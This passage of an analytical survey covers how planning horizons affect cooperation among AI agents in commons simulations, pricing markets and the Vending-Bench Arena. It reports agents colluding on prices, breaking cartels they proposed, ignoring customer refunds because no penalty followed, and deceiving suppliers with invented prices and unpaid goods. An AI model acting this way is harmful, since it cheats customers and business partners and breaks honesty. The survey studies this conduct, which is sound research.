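or δ ≥ 5/6, which means an expected six months or more of fishing. A myopic fisher takes the 60. A fisher with k = 2 who trusts the other four plans to take 10 now and 60 next month, and puts off emptying the lake every month in the same way as the two-step planner in the weekly swap.

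If all five fishers take as much as they can, each gets about 20 tons. Steady fishing brings in that much in two months, so the group does better with restraint whenever δ is above 1/2. But when δ is between 1/2 and 5/6, each fisher who expects the others to hold back gains by taking more. Even a patient fisher can reasonably empty the lake if they expect the others to do it first, so a collapse doesn't prove that the fishers were short-sighted.

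*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts language models in this position using a simulation called GovSim. It includes the lake above and two other settings with the same mathematics, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. Five copies of one model choose their catches privately and at the same time. The simulation then makes each catch public, and the agents discuss it in plain language. The stock collapses for good if it falls below 5, and a run counts as a survival if it lasts 12 months. The table gives averages for some of the models, each over 15 runs, five per setting.

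| Model | Runs that survived (%) | Months survived | Catch per agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 110B | 20.0 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

An agent could have caught 120 tons over the year by fishing sustainably. Agents running Claude 3 Haiku and several other models caught 20 tons each, a fifth of the lake's fish, because they emptied the lake in the first month.

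Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to models' inability to work out how greedy choices affect the group in the long run. They tested each model on 150 problems for each of four skills and compared the scores with how long its groups survived. The best predictor of survival was how often a model, choosing alone, picked a sustainable catch. This score accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models, although no model picked a sustainable catch more than about 30% of the time. The result counts against distrust as the main cause of failure, since the test involved no other agents. However, it is a correlation across a small number of models, and more capable models probably do better on both measures for many reasons.

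A separate experiment added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where "universalization" means asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units. But the sentence included the sustainable amount, so the models didn't have to do the calculation they had found difficult. The result shows that the models could use a forecast, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could learn to make one.

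Among the four models that survived in more than a tenth of their runs, agents overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk to one another. In most conversations, agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. An agent that can't forecast the state of the lake can still keep to a limit that another agent proposes.

### Newer models and harder versions

All the models in GovSim date from 2024 or earlier, and later simulations change the rules as well as the models. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs for each. The lake and its growth are the same as in GovSim, but each agent needs 7 units a month and drops out permanently if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. With a full lake, 72.5% of runs lasted 12 rounds, and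 52.5% did so without any agent starving.

In a harder version, the lake's capacity falls during the game until it yields only 32.5 units a month, less than the 35 that five agents need. The early surplus is just large enough to cover the later shortage, so all five can survive if they save from the start. This tests foresight more directly than the original game, and all five agents survived in only 5% of runs. When fish were plentiful, allowing the agents to write and vote on binding rules raised the share of runs in which everyone survived from 52.5% to 75%, though the gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It made no difference in the harder version.

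In the harshest version, the lake can never feed all five members, so the group has to build up savings, accept starvation or remove a member. Turning on extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. All 11 successful groups removed members. All seven groups that first removed a member within the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. Rehm treats this comparison as only suggestive, because groups healthy enough to act early might have survived anyway.

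The agents wrote removal laws but usually voted them down. In a controlled test, Rehm had agents vote on two forms of essentially the same law. It passed 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and the ballot showed who would be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen in a later crisis. An agent that gives little weight to future rounds would vote this way, but so would one reluctant to harm a named peer. Agents that saw the full source code, and so could work out the later removal, still voted very differently on the two forms.

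*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) varies the balance of power among four agents. They share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds, and the pool doubles each round, up to that limit. In one version, all four agents are equal. In another, a "boss" moves last and can take up to $30, like the others. In the third, a "king" moves last and can take everything that remains. The table shows the percentage of five runs in which the pool survived.

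| Model | Equal power | With a boss | With a king |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The results with equal power look much better than GovSim's, but the game is also easier. An agent's payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left in the pool. If all four agents take a sustainable $15, each gets 20. If one of them takes the maximum of $30 instead, it gets 21.25, only 1.25 more. In GovSim, a fisher who empties the lake gets six times a sustainable catch.

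The king's choice is a simple test of look-ahead. If the other three each take $15, the king gets a payoff of 25 by taking the remaining $75, or 20 by taking only $15. Taking everything ends the game, so a king that takes even one more round into account should hold back. GPT-4o mini's kings took 96% of what the others left, and the pool lasted one round. A myopic agent would do this, but so might one that expected the others to ruin the pool anyway.

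In the surviving runs of GPT-4o and o3, the king took very little from the shared pool at first and a large share only in the last round. This is last-round defection, like Gemini 3 Pro's in the prisoner's dilemma. A survival rate of 100% therefore doesn't mean the agents would leave anything for whoever uses the pool next.

Although GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o, it did worse as king, with the pool lasting 3.8 rounds on average. This fits a wider pattern that *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes in experiments on public goods and coordination, where stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. Reasoning models did better in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), a simulation capped at 50 rounds. Groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached the cap, while groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o agents typically lasted about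 30 rounds. Some groups of smaller models that started out altruistic harvested too little and starved, so restraint can also fail when agents don't forecast correctly.

How an agent structures its reasoning can matter as much as which model it uses. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without letting the agents communicate. When each agent predicted what the others would do and responded, the total catch was 207. It rose to 400 when each agent instead worked out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, then took its own part. They argue that copies of one model make the same prediction about one another and react the same way, so predicting the others doesn't help them coordinate.

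### When training stops counting

A model's planning horizon depends partly on how its developers trained it. Reinforcement learning is divided into episodes, and nothing that happens after an episode ends affects what the agent learns from it. If a purchasing agent trains on episodes of a single Friday, rejects earn more than sound parts, so training pushes it towards rejects. If the episodes last ten Fridays and the partner plays grim trigger, steady honesty earns more than cheating from the start, so training pushes the agent towards honesty, even if the agent and its instructions are the same in both cases.

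*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) distinguishes two reasons an episode might end, which call for different treatments.

When a task has a real time limit, the agent should know how much time is left, because the same situation can call for different actions at different times. Suppose a fisher trains for 12-month seasons alongside four others who each take 10 tons every month. If it can see the calendar, it learns to take 10 tons a month for 11 months and 60 in the last, for a total of 170. If it can't see the calendar and doesn't remember earlier months, a full lake looks the same every month, so the fisher has to follow one rule throughout. Emptying the lake at once yields 60 tons, emptying it with a 5% chance each month yields about 115 on average, and never emptying it yields 120, so the fisher learns to take 10 tons every month.

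Telling the agent how much time is left therefore helps its own score but harms the lake, because it teaches the agent to defect in the last round. Withholding the time left only works if the agent can't tell where it is in the season. A language model with a complete record of earlier rounds can count them, and if the prompt also gives the total, it can work out how many are left.

In other tasks, the limit exists only because training has to stop somewhere. The fish would keep growing, but the software resets the lake after 12 months. If training treats the reset as a real end, the fisher learns to empty the lake just before it, although deployment has no such reset. To prevent this, Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means adding the estimated future value of the situation in which the episode broke off. With δ = 0.9, a full lake is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 to a fisher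 who keeps taking 10 tons. In the last training month, restraint then scores 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100 and emptying the lake scores 60.

Bootstrapping works only as well as its estimate of future value. That estimate is easy to make for a lake where the fish population grows at a known rate. For a business relationship, the training process would need to know what a supplier's goodwill is worth, and tasks that end when a program grades the answer provide no information about that.

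### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Even with long episodes, two agents that train together can both learn to defect. An ordinary learning agent updates its behavior to increase its own payoff as if its partner's policy were fixed, but the partner is also learning, and what it learns depends on how the agent treats it.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, usually known as LOLA. Let V_A be agent A's expected payoff, and let θ_A and θ_B be the numbers that determine how A and B behave. An ordinary learner changes θ_A in the direction that increases V_A(θ_A, θ_B). A LOLA agent changes it in the direction that increases

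V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B),

where Δθ_B is the change that B is about to make in order to increase its own payoff. Since Δθ_B depends on θ_A, the agent takes account of how its present behavior will affect what B learns. It looks ahead over one step of learning instead of one round of play.

In the weekly swap, for example, suppose agent B sends sound parts half the time, at random, and A is considering three rules. The table shows A's average weekly payoff under each rule and how B's would change if B sent sound parts 51% of the time instead.

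| A's rule | A's payoff now | Effect on B of being more honest | A's payoff once B has learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always send sound parts | €1,500 | Loses about €20 a week | 0 |
| Always send rejects | €3,000 | Loses about €10 a week | €1,000 |
| Tit-for-tat | €2,250 | Gains about €20 a week | €3,000 |

An ordinary learner compares the payoffs in the second column and moves towards always sending rejects. B then learns to do the same, and both end up with €1,000. Only tit-for-tat makes honesty profitable for B, and an agent can see the advantage of playing it only if it considers what B will learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to play much like tit-for-tat, while two ordinary learners ended up defecting.

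LOLA has a short horizon, since it anticipates only one learning step. It also assumes that the partner learns in the ordinary way, which is false when both agents use LOLA. An agent has to know its partner's payoffs and estimate how the partner will change, which is much easier in a simulation than when the agents belong to different companies.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas made language models more opportunistic, even though the models had been inclined to cooperate beforehand. They then trained models with Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that favors actions that benefit both sides when the interaction has gone well so far. These agents earned more together and still resisted exploitation by greedy partners.

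The first result is more worrying for owners of deployed agents. Further training on a reward that counts only the payoff to the model's own side can remove a cooperative habit the model learned from its training text. A firm that fine-tunes a purchasing agent on past savings should therefore retest it on repeated deals with partners that remember earlier ones.

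## Competing sellers with short and long horizons

The two parts manufacturers both gain from cooperating and no outsider loses, whereas competing sellers who collude to keep prices high gain at their customers' expense. Collusion is tacit when the sellers make no agreement and each keeps its price up only because it expects a cut to provoke retaliation. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter a myopic seller, so customers may be better off when pricing agents are short-sighted.

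### The patience needed to hold up a price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a market that later experimenters have copied. Two sellers each make a product for $1 and set their prices at the same time in every round. If they charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1's share of the customers is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

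The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. The cheaper seller gets more customers, but the other still gets some. With 1,000 customers a round, the formula gives these profits, in dollars.

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge $1.47 | 223 | 223 |
| Both charge $1.80 | 327 | 327 |
| A charges $1.61, B charges $1.80 | 364 | 225 |
| Both charge $1.92 | 337 | 337 |

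In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for both firms to charge $1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.92, the monopoly price. If B charges $1.80, A's most profitable reply is $1.61.

Suppose both sellers play grim trigger, charging $1.80 until one of them cuts its price and $1.47 from then on. Write π_C for the collusive profit (327), π_D for the profit from deviating (364) and π_N for the competitive profit (223). As in the weekly swap, the threshold for δ is the one-time gain from cheating (π_D − π_C) divided by the sum of that gain and the loss per later round (π_C − π_N), so the price holds when

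δ ≥ (π_D − π_C)/(π_D − π_N).

Here the threshold is 37/141, or about 0.26.

The condition must hold for each seller, so whether the price lasts depends on the less patient one. Suppose A's δ is 0.95 and B's is 0.2. B expects 409 in total from holding the price and 420 from undercutting, so it undercuts. A can work this out in advance and therefore has no reason to hold the price until B undercuts.

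The sellers might still sustain a lower price. The threshold is about 0.10 for a price of $1.60, 0.17 for $1.70 and 0.39 for the monopoly price, so B would keep to $1.70 if A did. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that the threshold rises with the target price in a simpler market where sellers can choose only the collusive or the competitive price. A seller with δ = 0 fails the condition at every price above the competitive level.

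### Pricing programs before and after language models

Calvano and colleagues had programs set prices using Q-learning, a method that starts with no knowledge of markets. Each program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each price in each situation. After every round, it moves one estimate towards the profit it just earned plus δ times the best value available next. Pairs of these programs learned to price above the competitive level and to answer a price cut with several rounds of low prices that gradually eased. Collusion weakened when both programs had a lower δ. The practical threat was limited because the programs need long and costly training and a competitor can easily exploit them.

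Language models need no such training to set high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) instructed pricing agents to maximize long-term profit. The prompts never mentioned collusion or retaliation and didn't reveal that the competitor was a program. Pairs of agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Prices were high both when the prompt repeated the emphasis on long-term profit and when it mentioned that a lower price could sell more units, but they were higher with the long-term emphasis, and profits were close to those of a monopoly. A firm that tells its agent to focus on the long term can therefore raise prices for customers without intending to.

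The study also offers some of the best evidence that fear of retaliation helps keep prices up. Fish and colleagues reset a simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the replacement. Prices also stayed above competitive levels when the prompt told agents to discount the future, when the two firms used different pricing agents, and when the model was the newer GPT-5.2.

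### Patience set by a prompt

Keppo and colleagues used the same market to test pairs of agents with different horizons. Their main agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter open-weight reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The prompt told each agent to maximize its discounted profits and stated its discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a myopic one. It included the production cost but not the demand formula or the number of rounds. Every round, the agent also saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with the pricing plan it had written the round before.

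A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. The table gives averages over ten runs per pair.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Lift above $1.47 | Rounds until the run ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two myopic | $1.47 | About 0% | 159 |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
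| Two patient, one with a 14-billion-parameter model | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |

The two matched pairs fit the condition. A δ of 0.95 is far above the 0.39 needed to sustain even the monopoly price, though the patient agents raised prices only about three-quarters of the way to that level. A δ of 0 rules out any price increase. Because Keppo and colleagues used only these two extremes, the results can't show whether the agents respond to the threshold or just to being told that the future doesn't count.

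When the models differed in size, the larger one kept its price steady and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it. Collusion took longer to form than between models of the same size, but it raised prices almost as much, so differences in ability protect customers less than differences in patience do.

### Why the mixed pair still charged more

When a patient seller faced a myopic one, the average price was 10% above the competitive level, although the condition predicts no increase. Keppo and colleagues say this result agrees with their model in direction because the mixed pair charged less than the patient pair, but the 10% increase still needs explaining.

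The condition covers only whether both sellers hold a common price, but a myopic seller's best price depends on what its rival charges. If the patient seller stays at $1.65 whatever happens, the myopic seller's most profitable price in that round is about $1.55 instead of $1.47. A myopic seller that expects its rival to stay there will therefore charge more, even though it ignores future profits.

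A patient seller can profit from this. By the demand formula, its best steady price is about $1.64, which earns it $237 a round, compared with $223 under competition. It could earn $254 in any one round by cutting its price to $1.50, but the myopic seller would follow it down and both would drift back to $1.47. Only one seller therefore needs to be patient for the higher price to hold. Economists call this price leadership, and the myopic seller, as the follower, benefits more than the leader, earning about $295 a round.

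The run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail looks much like this. The patient agent averaged $1.65, almost exactly the best price for a leader. The myopic agent averaged $1.60, about five cents above its best reply. That mistake cost it only about 1% of its profit, a loss that an agent learning demand from its own sales could easily miss. The prompt may also have encouraged the mistake, because it required every agent, including those with a discount factor of 0, to write a pricing strategy for future rounds.

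Price leadership doesn't explain the results for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that Keppo and colleagues tested as a check, with five runs per pair. Two patient agents averaged $2.31, a mixed pair $2.00, and two myopic agents $1.05. The order is the same as before, but the prices make little sense. A myopic seller's best price is always between $1.25 and about $1.80, whatever its rival charges. The patient agents overshot the monopoly price by so much that each would earn about $239 a round, hardly more than under competition. The discount factor in the prompt evidently affected GPT-5-mini's prices, but the agents can't have been calculating the best price for that discount factor.

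Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The patient pair's average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, which would leave each firm about $22 a round. An owner who adds such an instruction should check that the agent still earns a normal profit.

### Cuts that a rival may not notice

Patience supports a high price only if the other seller is likely to notice a cut. Keppo and colleagues extend the condition by letting ρ be the chance that the rival detects a deviation:

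δ ≥ (π_D − π_C)/(π_D − π_C + ρ(π_C − π_N)).

At a price of $1.80, the threshold rises from 0.26 when detection is certain to 0.42 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.78 at ρ = 0.1.

In the experiment, one agent saw only its own prices, sales and profits. In the reported run, it stayed at $1.60 while its better-informed rival tested lower prices and settled at $1.55. The uninformed agent could still have detected this cut from its own sales, which would have fallen by about 9% when the rival moved from $1.60 to $1.55. Since demand in this market has no random element, a drop in sales at an unchanged price could only mean that the rival had cut its price. The low price therefore partly reflects how poorly the agent used its sales figures.

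### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues report that collusion becomes harder as the number of patient sellers grows. Prices took 195 rounds to settle with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four. With five, they had not settled after 1,000 rounds. The reported lifts for two, three, four and five sellers are 22%, 36%, 11% and 3%.

These percentages compare every group with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join the market, so the fixed benchmark understates how far prices in the larger groups rise above the competitive level. The following comparison uses the demand formula.

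| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | δ needed for the monopoly price | Agents' price | Lift above own competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 0.39 | $1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 0.49 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 0.56 | $1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 0.62 | $1.51 | 15% |

Five sellers still charged about 15% more than the competitive price. That figure is based on $1.51, the lowest of their five prices in the last round, so their average was probably higher. Three sellers reached the full monopoly price of $2.00, although agents might also settle on that round number without any calculation.

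More sellers raise the patience required, since a seller that undercuts takes customers from more rivals at once. But even 0.62 is well below the 0.95 in the prompts, so impatience can't explain why the larger groups charged less. The agents' written reasons grew more defensive as the groups grew, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the others was the main obstacle. This agrees with the folk theorem, under which patient players can settle on many different prices, so they still have to find one that all of them expect.

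### A language model against a Q-learning program

The pairing with Q-learning also separates patience from expectations. Keppo and colleagues first trained two Q-learning programs against each other until their preferred prices hadn't changed for 100,000 rounds, then paired one of them with a language-model agent. Both sellers had a δ of 0.95, so they easily met the patience condition.

Prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds in any of the 20 runs. The lowest price in the final round averaged $1.51 (a lift of 2%) when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and $1.58 (8%) when it was still learning. In its written reasoning, the language model described a steady price as an invitation to cooperate. The Q-learning program kept switching prices because its table reflected only what had been profitable against another program like itself.

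Keppo and colleagues say this disrupts collusion entirely, but the result for the program that was still learning hardly supports that. Its 8% lift is slightly above the 7% for unequal access to data, a case they class as weakened collusion, and the 8% is based on the lower of the two prices instead of an average.

### What the pricing experiments leave open

Keppo and colleagues state that their design cannot identify why the agents keep prices high. An agent may reason about retaliation or repeat textbook claims about price wars from its training data. The researchers argue that customers pay the same either way, which is a good reason for regulators to measure prices. The cause matters more to an owner who wants to predict how an agent will behave in an unfamiliar market, because reasoning would still apply there and a remembered rule might not.

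The experiments also omit the most direct test of the theory, which is to force one agent to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates. High prices can come from a threat of retaliation, from price leadership, or from an agent's habit of not undercutting anyone. The replaced-reasoning experiment of Fish and colleagues supports the first explanation, but it shows the effect of worrying about price wars, not whether a rival would start one.

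Each full run took two to three days of computing, so Keppo and colleagues limited themselves to ten runs per condition and make claims only about the direction of each effect. They also varied only one difference between sellers at a time. Real competitors differ in patience, data, prompts and models at once, and the combined effect of those differences may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

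### When sellers can talk

Sellers that can write to each other can agree on a price instead of finding one by trial and error. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents, each told to maximize its own profit, paid the same wholesale price of 10. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on minimum prices.

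Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone doesn't establish it, because sellers of identical goods also end up with identical prices, just above cost, when they compete hard. The price level would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic doesn't give it for this version of the game. It also doesn't state how many rounds the agents expected to play, so the experiment provides no evidence about how much patience the collusion required.

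Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model make similar choices in similar situations. This could allow collusion even without a long horizon, because an agent that expects its copies to cut prices whenever it does gains nothing from a cut, even in a single round. But the two myopic agents in Keppo's experiment were also copies of one model, and they priced competitively. Similarity can also undo cooperation. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all defected at the same time, which reduced their total rewards.

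### A year of competing vending machines

The longest competition among sellers is the Arena, the competitive version of *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, created the benchmark. A model receives $500 and a vending machine, and its score is its bank balance after one simulated year. It has to find suppliers, set prices and answer customers' complaints. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

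In July 2026, Andon Labs reported on an Arena contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, the models knew that the others were AIs but saw them only under human pseudonyms. They could complain to management, which never intervened.

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first cartel, asking the others not to sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. As soon as they agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5 lost all its water sales overnight and matched the price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

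A long horizon didn't protect this truce because matching a price cut to the penny, as Opus 5 did, is a very weak deterrent. Suppose the location sells 90 bottles a day, customers always choose the cheapest machine, and machines with equal prices share the sales. Each seller earns $19.50 a day at $2.15. One that cuts to $2.14 alone sells all 90 bottles and earns $57.60, a gain of $38.10. If the others responded by selling at cost for good, the cheater would lose more than it gained within two days. If they only match its price, each seller earns $19.20, so the cheater loses 30 cents a day and its gain takes 127 days to cancel out. The threshold for keeping the truce is a daily δ of 0.66 if the others respond by selling at cost and 0.992 if they match.

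Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in every run. At one point it recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar schemes. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 when playing alone, so it made less in competition despite breaking the most truces.

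It is unclear whether the prompts gave the agents the end date, or when in the year the 14 truces broke. The dates would matter because the theory predicts fairly precisely when breaking a truce pays. If every agent knew the last day and expected the others to retaliate by selling at cost, a single cut to $2.14 would pay only in the last two days. If they instead expected the others to match the cut, it would pay at any time in roughly the last four months. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the first agreement immediately, so that breach doesn't look like last-round defection, and the model may never have meant to keep its promise.

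How Opus 5 handled refunds shows more clearly that it looked for later consequences. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over the six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. TechRepublic reports that in one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. This reasoning can be correct even for an agent with a year ahead of it, if customers never react to how it treated them.

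Some models have colluded more than others in these simulations, and the game's length can't explain the difference because the competition always lasts a year. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages, so it may have colluded more partly because it interacted with the others more.

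By September the pattern had changed again. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded. Over four Arena games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930. All three still deceived their suppliers, for instance by inventing past prices or keeping goods they hadn't paid for.

According to Inc. Russia, the researchers cautioned that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the results are closer to individual observations than to a firm ranking of the models.

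## How much of the past an agent can see

The sellers in the pricing experiments could punish a price cut only because they had a record of earlier prices and sales. According to *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, players who remember nothing can use only unconditional strategies, such as cooperating with a fixed probability, so they cannot reciprocate.

In several experiments with language models, cooperation fell as the record of past interactions grew, so a longer record does not always help.

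### How many rounds a threat needs

Suppose the other firm's agent sees the last L Fridays and sends rejects whenever that record contains a crate of rejects from its partner. With L = 1, this is tit-for-tat. An agent that cheats once and then sends sound parts until its record is clean gains 2 on the first Friday. It then loses 3 on each of the next L Fridays, when it gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating once doesn't pay if

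3(δ + δ² + … + δᴸ) ≥ 2.

For L = 1 this gives the tit-for-tat threshold of 2/3, and for L = 2 about 0.46. The agent could also cheat every week from then on, but it gains nothing by doing so if δ is at least 1/2, which is also the threshold against grim trigger. In this game, a partner that sees two Fridays therefore deters cheating as well as one that sees them all.

A longer record makes mistakes more expensive without strengthening the threat. After one packing error, a firm has to accept rejects for L weeks, at a cost of €3,000 a week. If both agents follow the rule and L is 2 or more, they never recover, because each agent's retaliation puts a new crate of rejects in the other's record. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) describes a milder delay in recovery in a simulation where one partner cuts its contribution for one period. Full cooperation returned within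 three periods when the memory was one period long, but the other partner's negative response lasted ten periods when the memory was ten.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in other games too, a finite but long enough record can sustain cooperation in a Nash equilibrium whenever cooperation is better for everyone than some equilibrium of the one-round game and δ is high enough.

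People also seem to cooperate best with a short record. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with a random and anonymous partner each time. Players saw only their last few rounds with their current partner, from none to four. Without any history, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 10%. It was highest, at about 60%, with two rounds of history, and significantly lower with four.

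Ma and colleagues found that showing players more history had two opposing effects. Players were less likely to defect after a longer unbroken record of cooperation. But after unbroken defection, players who saw only one round returned to cooperation more often than those who saw more. The researchers fitted a formula to the most common type of player, who cooperates if the partner has mostly cooperated. If the partner cooperated in every round shown, the formula puts this player's chance of cooperating at 70% with one round of history, 91% with two and 99% with four. If the partner cooperated in half the rounds shown, the chance falls from 80% with two rounds to 76% with four.

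### The Memory Curse

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested language models on much longer records. They had copies of each of seven open-weight models play one another in four games. These were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player gains a lot by betraying a partner who cooperates, and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gets 2 extra points and the other loses 2. A pair does best if both claim 5, but each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other.

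The agents played up to 500 rounds and saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80. At every history length, Liu and colleagues told them that there was a 99% chance of another round with the same player and that they should maximize their long-run total payoff. The thresholds for δ against grim trigger lie between 0.25 and 0.63 in these games, so the stated chance was always high enough to support cooperation. The agents wrote out their reasoning before each move. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for some of the 28 combinations of model and game, each averaged over three runs.

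| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 1.4 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 3.8 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
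| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, trust game | 5.3 | 98.0 | 90.2 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |

Liu and colleagues call the decline a "memory curse" and find it in 18 of the 28 combinations. In 15 of those, cooperation fell by more than 20 points when the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds. The other three all involve Mistral-7B, whose cooperation in the trust game fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%.

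They class the remaining ten combinations as immune because cooperation stayed at 95% or more. That is true only when agents saw at least two rounds of history, and even then Qwen2.5-Coder fell to 90.2% in the trust game. Immunity also depends on the game as well as the model, since GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and almost never in the trust game when it saw 80 rounds. Some averages combine very different runs. In the traveler's dilemma with 40 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% cooperation with a standard deviation of 46.6 points.

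Agents usually cooperated little when they saw no history, as theory predicts, but probably not for the reason the theory gives. The standard prompt stated that the other player would see the agent's current choice in future rounds, so an agent that believed this had as much reason to fear retaliation with no history as with two rounds of it. But without history, it had no sign that its partner was cooperating.

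### Less foresight or less trust

Liu and colleagues argue that a long history makes a model reason more about the past and less about the future. On this account, the agent's effective planning horizon shrinks even though the prompt describes the same future. Another explanation is that the agent looks just as far ahead but trusts its partner less, since even a patient agent does best to defect against a partner it expects to defect.

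Some of the reasoning fits this second explanation. With two rounds of history, Gemma 3 switched to cooperation in round 3 of a trust game to break a run of defections. With 80 rounds of history, it noted in round 256 that its partner kept defecting and saw no reason to stop defecting itself. Continuing to defect was the right choice given what it expected.

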